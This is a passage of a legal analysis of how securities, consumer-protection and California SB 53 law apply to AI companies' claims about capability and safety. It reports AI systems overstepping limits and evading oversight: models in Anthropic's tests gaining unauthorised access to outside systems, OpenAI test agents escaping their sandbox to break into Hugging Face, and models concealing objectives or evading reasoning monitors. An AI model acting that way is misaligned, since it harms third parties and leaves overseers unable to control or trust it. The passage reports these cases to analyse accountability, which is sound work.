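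British claimants have no equivalent of the American presumption that every investor relies on the market price. In 2024 the High Court rejected claims against Barclays by funds that had never read the information they complained about, though another judge allowed similar claims against Standard Chartered to continue in 2025. Unlike Rule 10b-5, UK law also protects people who kept their shares because of a false statement.

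If the maker of Larch 2 had listed in London, a fund that read the 82% figure in an annual report could sue. An index fund that bought the shares automatically would have a much weaker case, although in the US it could join the group action.

### What listed companies write about AI

Securities law gives companies reasons to be vague. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined what companies wrote in 33,064 SEC filings, all from companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as describing actual use only if it named an AI technology and an application, and stated that the company was already using it, so a plan to build a system for routing customers' requests didn't count.

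The average filing in 2023–2025 contained 6.3 times as many passages about AI as in 2017–2022, but only 3.3 times as many that described actual use. The share describing actual use therefore fell from about 26% to 13%, and readers now have to get through far more general material to find the concrete passages.

The fall also appears within individual industries and in annual reports alone, so a change in the mix of companies or documents doesn't explain it. The exact percentages are less certain. A small language model classified the passages, and Karasan corrected its results using 1,000 passages that a person had checked, partly with the help of AI. No second person checked them independently.

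The study doesn't show that companies lied, because Karasan compared passages with one another, not with what the companies were doing. A passage that doesn't describe use may be a sensible warning about a risk. But most of the growth was in general or unclear statements rather than plans or trials. Such statements are the hardest to sue over, since many would be puffery, and they give investors the least information.

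British companies' warnings show a similar pattern. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had what Jaworski and Sutton considered substantive disclosure, meaning that the company explained how the harm could happen and gave concrete measures or targets. Their example of a sentence that could appear in any report is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business." Only seven of all the reports described harm that AI had already caused.

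Most companies in both studies use AI rather than develop it. A company whose whole business is building powerful models has much more to explain.

### Anthropic's registration statement and Section 11

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement for its first public share sale, on October 26, 2026. On November 18 the SEC declared the statement effective, which allowed the sale to proceed, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day and the sale to close on November 20. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the company's proposed range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

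Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it much easier to sue over a registration statement than over a launch post.

| Question | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements count? | Any that investors could be expected to rely on | Only the registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| What state of mind is necessary? | Knowledge or recklessness | None for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care |
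| Do omissions count? | If they make a statement misleading | Also if SEC rules required the missing fact |
| Must investors show reliance? | Yes, often through the market price | Usually not |
| Who has to explain the loss? | Investors must link it to the falsehood | The company must show that something else caused it |

Even an honest mistake can therefore make the company liable. Suppose a grading error that nobody could have noticed led the maker of Larch 2 to put the 82% figure in its S-1. The company would have a good defence under Rule 10b-5, but under Section 11 it would have to compensate investors if the figure was material, unless it could show that something else caused their losses.

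In Anthropic's case, an investor who paid $83 and sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share if the registration statement contained a material falsehood. The company could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in AI shares. Section 11 limits damages to the offering price, so the theoretical maximum for the 980 million shares is about $81 billion. The investor also has to show that the shares came from this offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023).

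Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor for forecasts, along with several other kinds of transaction it thought especially open to abuse. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no public record of past forecasts to check new ones against, and it has a strong motive to be optimistic. New investors also depend heavily on a document the company wrote. Judges may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, so the company has a legal reason to include many of them.

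Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, the longest among the technology companies compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The next longest had 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600 when it went public as Facebook.

### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and keys, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

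The company also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It described its safeguards as incomplete and said that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". After the Facebook case, the words "have been" are valuable protection, because if someone gets around the safeguards next year and the shares fall, investors will find it hard to argue that Anthropic presented the danger as purely theoretical.

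Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure alignment, meaning whether its models behave as intended. It attributed this to its models becoming better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Nolan adds that the models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work that is supposed to detect misalignment.

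Like Nolan, Mills emphasised how extreme these warnings were, and called the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He argues that in the filing Anthropic mentions existential risk, the largest risk, only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment problems as fairly ordinary.

The text partly supports this complaint. Its main sentence on the subject begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", but doesn't name these people or say how likely they think the danger is. The text also says that advanced AI could be catastrophic if people develop it *without* appropriate safeguards. It admits separately that Anthropic's safeguards are incomplete, and readers have to connect the two statements themselves.

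People at Anthropic have been blunter elsewhere. Chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that using AI to build more capable AI is Anthropic's core business plan.

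The filing is therefore milder than what Anthropic's own staff say in public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes it for a different reason, that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. This is largely because the legal purpose of a prospectus is to inform potential investors. Chakravorti wants a second kind of prospectus for the public.

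Leaving Amodei's estimate out of a registration statement would probably not make Anthropic liable under Section 11. The figure was already public, so investors could take it into account, and it is an opinion about something nobody knows how to measure. It is easier to imagine a suit over a more limited failure, such as an undisclosed break-in or a false figure for how often the safeguards work. If a system card contradicted the filing, the laws written for frontier developers might also apply.

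Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors can also use Rule 10b-5 to challenge its later launch posts and system cards. Under *Omnicare*, an opinion such as "we believe this model is well aligned" can mislead if the company leaves out serious doubts about its basis. Anthropic has warned investors that its tests of alignment may become less reliable, and they could cite that warning against it. If the tests do become less reliable, Anthropic would need to disclose how far it still trusts them when it relies on them to reassure people about a new model.

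## Deciding whether a claim deceived customers

A software company that bought Larch 2 because of the claim that it "fixes 82% of software bugs" may have lost money without owning shares in its maker. In the US, consumer-protection law covers this kind of loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can enforce.

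### What makes a claim deceptive

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. An honest grading error would therefore not protect the maker of Larch 2 under this policy, though it could defeat a securities fraud suit under Rule 10b-5.

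Whether a claim is deceptive depends on how customers would understand it. Larch 2's makers tested it on 400 bug reports from public projects, but a reasonable buyer would expect it to fix about 82% of the buyer's own bugs. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A footnote about the test may not help, because the FTC expects companies to put important qualifications where people will notice them. A claim aimed at a particular group, such as doctors or parents, is judged by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

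The FTC presumes that explicit claims about a product are material, so an exact figure for how well a product does its main job is almost always material.

The company must also have had a reasonable basis for the claim, called substantiation, when it made the claim. If an advertisement mentions a test, the company must have at least that test as evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. Claims about a program that summarises patients' records need much better evidence than claims about one that recommends films. If the makers of Larch 2 had guessed the 82% figure and a later test confirmed it, they would still have broken the rule.

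This rule is mainly useful to governments. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act. They can sue under most state laws, but they usually have to show a loss. In California, they must also prove that a claim was false, while public prosecutors can demand to see the evidence for it. A competitor can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but generally has to prove falsity too.

### Workado's 98%

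Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *ContentatScaleAI Complaint* alleges that Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy although it had not built or trained the model inside the tool. The model's developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, but Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. Workado had never tested the tool on such writing and relied on results the developers had published online.

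The model correctly classified only around 53% of non-academic AI-generated text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The 98% figure may have been about right for scholarly abstracts. If so, Workado made the same mistake as Larch 2's makers, who tested one kind of material and advertised the result as if it applied to every kind.

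An official quoted in the FTC press release said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53% figure doesn't quite establish that. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* describes it as the share of AI-written text that the model caught, so accuracy also depends on how often the model wrongly flags human text. On an equal mix of AI and human texts, a detector that catches 53% of the AI texts is right about 76% of the time if it wrongly flags 2% of the human texts, and about 52% of the time if it wrongly flags 50%. Both results are far below 98%, but only the second is close to a coin toss.

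Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final on August 28, 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports. The settlement required no payment. Workado may not claim that its detectors work unless it already has reliable evidence, and it must post a description of that evidence within a day of making such a claim online. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

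### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that gives hospital staff summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of under one in 100,000. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, who alleged that its accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

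To support a rate that low, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The figure also means little without a unit. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, each 20 sentences long. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would be one every 100 days, but one per 100,000 *sentences* would be one every five days. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe.

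Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises a figure like this over a five-year period, it must define the measure and explain the calculation, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses of its products. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said this was not a financial settlement.

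Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The Texas Attorney General announced in a press release that an investigation had "found" deceptive claims, but Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the release misrepresented the settlement. The settlement doesn't establish whether the rate was accurate. A regulator's press release warrants some of the same caution as a company's, and readers can check it against the terms the company agreed to.

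### The FTC's other AI cases

The FTC announced five AI cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of them were about deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of scheme, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The cases in the table, one from that group and three later ones, involve claims closer to ordinary statements about what a product can do. All four companies settled.

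| Company | Claim | FTC's allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It never tested whether the work was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged items such as laptops | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
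| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" | It lacked the evidence to say so | No such claims without reliable testing |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool did not do this | $1 million |

The payments are small partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Large penalties become possible once a company breaks an order.

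*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases about AI washing in 2025 and notes that many recent ones involve claims made to other businesses. The maker of Larch 2 would therefore not be exempt because it sells only to software companies. The FTC has also pursued vendors that supplied misleading sales material for other companies to use.

The agency has withdrawn one of its original five cases. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and its 2024 settlement banned it from offering any service that generates reviews. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set that order aside, in its first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might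 publish false reviews, not that any had. It compares the original theory to blaming pencil makers for what people write.

The Rytr case was about how customers might use the product, and the FTC had not accused Rytr of exaggerating what the product could do. In the same order, the commissioners wrote that companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do "should be held accountable", and cited DoNotPay as an example. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the FTC has stopped policing claims about what AI can do.

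### Advertising self-regulation

American advertisers also have a self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, which often acts on a competitor's complaint. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but it can refer a company that ignores them to the FTC. Fleischaker lists three recurring problems in its AI cases: features advertised before release, demonstrations of performance that the product can't consistently deliver, and productivity claims based on users' impressions.

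In April 2025 the division recommended that Apple change or drop the words "available now" in its advertising for Apple Intelligence, because some of the features shown, including improvements to the Siri assistant, had not come out. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would comply.

Two months later the division examined Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had surveyed users, and between 67% and 75% of them said Copilot made them more productive. The division accepted the survey as evidence of what users believed, but not as evidence that they got more done. To show that they did, Microsoft could have measured how long people took to do the same tasks with and without Copilot.

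In a December 2023 Google demonstration video, the company's Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about them in real time. Google had actually given it still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays before its answers. A video like this can mislead viewers about what using the product is like even if every answer in it is genuine.

### Florida and the eight states

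In 2026 several states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Everything in these suits is an allegation.

Florida filed first, on June 1, and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was not, and that it contributed to suicides and violence. The complaint also challenges more ordinary claims about ability, such as advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida complains that the advertisements didn't mention ChatGPT can be wrong.

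As evidence of unreliability, Florida cites an international study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about the news contained errors or misrepresentations. The study covered several companies' chatbots and tested them only on news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT handles farm records or data analysis. Florida would have a stronger case with tests of the tasks shown in the advertisements, using the version of ChatGPT available when the advertisements ran. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT has long displayed a warning under its chat box that it makes mistakes. That may not be enough, because a warning that customers see only after an advertisement has attracted them doesn't necessarily correct the impression the advertisement gave.

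On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it gave its app. Iowa's suit adds a count about the testing of autonomous agents. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

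The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to go far beyond correcting advertisements by restricting the development of self-improving models unless they can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding more, though no system can be perfect. "Industry-leading" is itself a claim about capability, and checking it would require comparable tests of other companies' chatbots.

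### California and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and California sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges what OpenAI told people about its control over its models. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that:

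- it tested models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, secure enough to stop them from getting out and doing damage
- it monitored its models robustly
- it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight

California alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public. The break-in alone doesn't prove this, because a well-designed test environment can still fail. The state's more damaging allegation is that OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks beforehand that agents had got out. The state also says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, the claim about constant oversight would be harder to defend than the one about secure sandboxes.

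California also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of this depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control and on the dates. If 80 serious escapes happened before OpenAI gave an assurance, that assurance would be very hard to justify. Minor ones discovered afterwards would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI lacked a reasonable basis for it. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about these incidents from state investigators.

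Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. Plaintiffs can therefore use a published framework as evidence against the company that wrote it.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which are much older and broader than its law for frontier AI developers. The nuisance claim doesn't require anyone to have been misled, so a court could find that OpenAI's assurances were accurate enough and still order it to test its models more safely.

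The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends largely on what a judge counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe $50,000 for ten misleading statements, or $5 billion if the judge counted each of a million readers as a separate violation. In an earlier California case over the marketing of surgical mesh, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

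OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. These steps may reduce the danger, and they count in OpenAI's favour if a judge has to decide what to order. But the charge of deception is about whether OpenAI had good grounds for its assurances when it gave them, so steps taken since the incident don't answer it.

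### Free products and the general public

Consumer law doesn't generally require a sale, so it can cover claims made to the many people who use ChatGPT without paying. In 2020 the FTC settled with the video-call company Zoom over an allegedly false claim that its calls had end-to-end encryption, even though many Zoom users paid nothing. Florida's law covers goods and services that a company provides "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and Florida emphasises that ChatGPT's default settings let OpenAI train on users' conversations. Whether the user paid matters more in private suits, because someone who used a free product may struggle to show a financial loss.

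How far the law protects people who aren't customers is less clear. A claim that test environments are secure might influence a business choosing between AI suppliers, which makes it material in the usual sense. But a city that relied on the same claim when deciding how well to protect its own network wasn't buying anything from OpenAI. California's attorney general can sue over statements likely to deceive the public without finding anyone who lost money, so the state can at least try to protect people who aren't customers. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the statement.

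Four advocacy groups must meet that requirement in a suit they brought in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe at length and argues that the warnings are correct, so the companies know they are selling something they can't control. A frank warning makes it harder to accuse a company of deceiving people, but it also helps prove what the company knew.

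### Free-speech defences

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so OpenAI would have little chance of defending a false advertisement on free-speech grounds. But an executive's opinion about how governments should regulate AI has very strong protection. Many statements about safety fall between the two.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit against Nike, which in the 1990s defended its treatment of factory workers in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. A Californian sued, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that these statements could count as commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. By the same reasoning, a blog post about how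 OpenAI tests its models could be commercial speech even if it isn't an advertisement.

System cards are harder to classify because they resemble research. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York held that a company couldn't sue for false advertising over a scientific article's conclusions when the article described its data and methods accurately and scientists disagreed about the subject. A developer could argue that its system card deserves similar protection. The argument would be weaker for a card that doesn't describe its methods, and for a launch post that repeats the card's conclusion without describing them.

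A different free-speech defence has received more attention. In suits over harmful conversations, AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks replies, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that even speech isn't automatically protected. This dispute is about what a chatbot tells its users, which is a separate issue from what a company claims about the chatbot.

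### Whether an assurance states a fact

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". The statement describes a value, and a court may well treat it as puffery. "Our agents cannot leave the test environment" is a factual claim that one escape would disprove. Fleischaker similarly distinguishes a company's plans from its present-tense claims, which need existing evidence.

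Most assurances about control are less clear-cut. "We use appropriate safeguards" gives no figure, but a reasonable customer would infer that the company has safeguards and some reason to think they work. The statement could therefore mislead if engineers had reported that the safeguards were failing. A promise such as "we will monitor our models continuously" is about the future when a company first publishes it, but if it stays on the website after the models are in use, readers will take it as a description of what the company is doing. The FTC has long treated broken promises about privacy as deceptive, and a state could argue that the same applies to broken promises in a safety framework.

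In the California case, the most useful evidence would be OpenAI's exact words, the date of each statement, and internal records showing what share of its tests it was monitoring on that date. The state would also want to know who had been told about earlier escapes. The state doesn't need to prove that anyone lied, but a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI was careless or dishonest would need the same records.

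### EU and UK consumer law

EU law prohibits claims that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims. The UK has similar rules, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company broke them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Britain's advertising code requires companies to hold evidence for their objective claims before they publish them. The consumer rules protect individuals, so a British company misled about Larch 2 would have to rely on separate rules about marketing to businesses, or on its contract.

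## Applying the laws written for frontier AI developers

Securities and consumer laws apply to businesses of every kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies specifically to companies that train the most powerful AI models. Since January 1, 2026, it has banned certain false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone bought a product or a share because of them.

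### Who has to comply, and what they must publish

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

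The threshold measures computing power, not ability. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. A company that trained only models of that size could mislead people about the models' dangers without breaking SB 53. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions.

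A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office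 of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

### Which false statements the ban covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

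- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to say anything "materially false or misleading" about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. The ban can apply to a podcast interview as well as a system card, because it isn't limited to official documents.

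Suppose that the maker of Larch 2 is a large frontier developer and that each statement in this table is false in a way that matters.

| Statement | Inside the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Larch 2 fixes 82% of software bugs" | No | It is about usefulness, not catastrophic risk |
| "Larch 2 never gives harmful medical advice" | No | Bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct |
| "Larch 2 cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" | Yes | It denies a risk in the definition |
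| "Larch 2 cannot attack a power grid by itself" | Yes | The model would be acting without human oversight |
| "Larch 2 cannot help a criminal attack a power grid" | Probably not | A person would be directing the attack |
| "Larch 2 could design a pandemic virus" | Yes | The ban also covers exaggerated danger |
| "We ran every test in our safety framework" | Yes | It is about following the framework |

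An inflated coding score is therefore a matter for consumer or securities law. But if the company wrote that Larch 2 was too poor at coding to carry out a major cyberattack, and reported a falsely low coding score to support this, the ban would cover that score.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The company would have a defence if a grading error that nobody could have noticed made Larch 2 look incapable of helping with a weapon. But if it sincerely believed the same thing after ten half-hearted attempts to elicit the capability, the state could argue that the belief was unreasonable. The exception makes SB 53 stricter than fraud law, which requires at least recklessness, but more lenient than the FTC's policy on deception, under which an honest mistake is no excuse.

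Legislators added this exception while considering the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among several changes that weakened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty also applies only to large developers. Frontier developers with less revenue are subject to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they break it.

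### Employees who know the test results

Employees are often the only people who can compare a public statement with unpublished results. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate, but not reports to journalists.

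SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a member of the communications staff who noticed that a launch post contradicted the test results probably wouldn't. That person would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the bill leaves in place. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protection, although outside contractors may do some of the testing.

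An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In a fraud case, this could make it harder for senior executives to claim that nobody had told them about a problem.

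### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to comply with the law. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability.

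As Forlini reported, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra listed no tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how the company's practices fit specific regulations.

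The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because Tier 3 is almost identical to the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had announced that Astra met. Loss of control is a more serious omission because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

A tier 2 model for loss of control is roughly equivalent to a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly when testers told them to try. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These results suggest that Astra might belong in tier 2 but don't settle the question.

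OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its promise. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". It promised to document the results of its assessments, but did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model.

That defence doesn't fully answer the allegation. In the same document, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could argue that the system card's discussion of monitoring and alignment is the summary, since SB 53 doesn't prescribe a format, but a court would have to decide whether a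 summary of results can omit the conclusion.

The state doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on the allegation as of early December 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, concerns the Hugging Face incident and mentions only in general terms that the office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The first page of the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53.

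The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group thought this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disagreed but admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's own monitoring, adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. If nobody can reliably test for an ability, the claim that a model lacks it is a weak reason to leave out a safeguard.

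### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 didn't require the company to tell anyone, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

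SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies even without a reportable incident. If OpenAI misled people about how it contained dangerous agents, it could have violated the law even though the break-in triggered no duty to report.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Monitoring records would help investigators check developers' later assurances about control of their models, if investigators could see the records.

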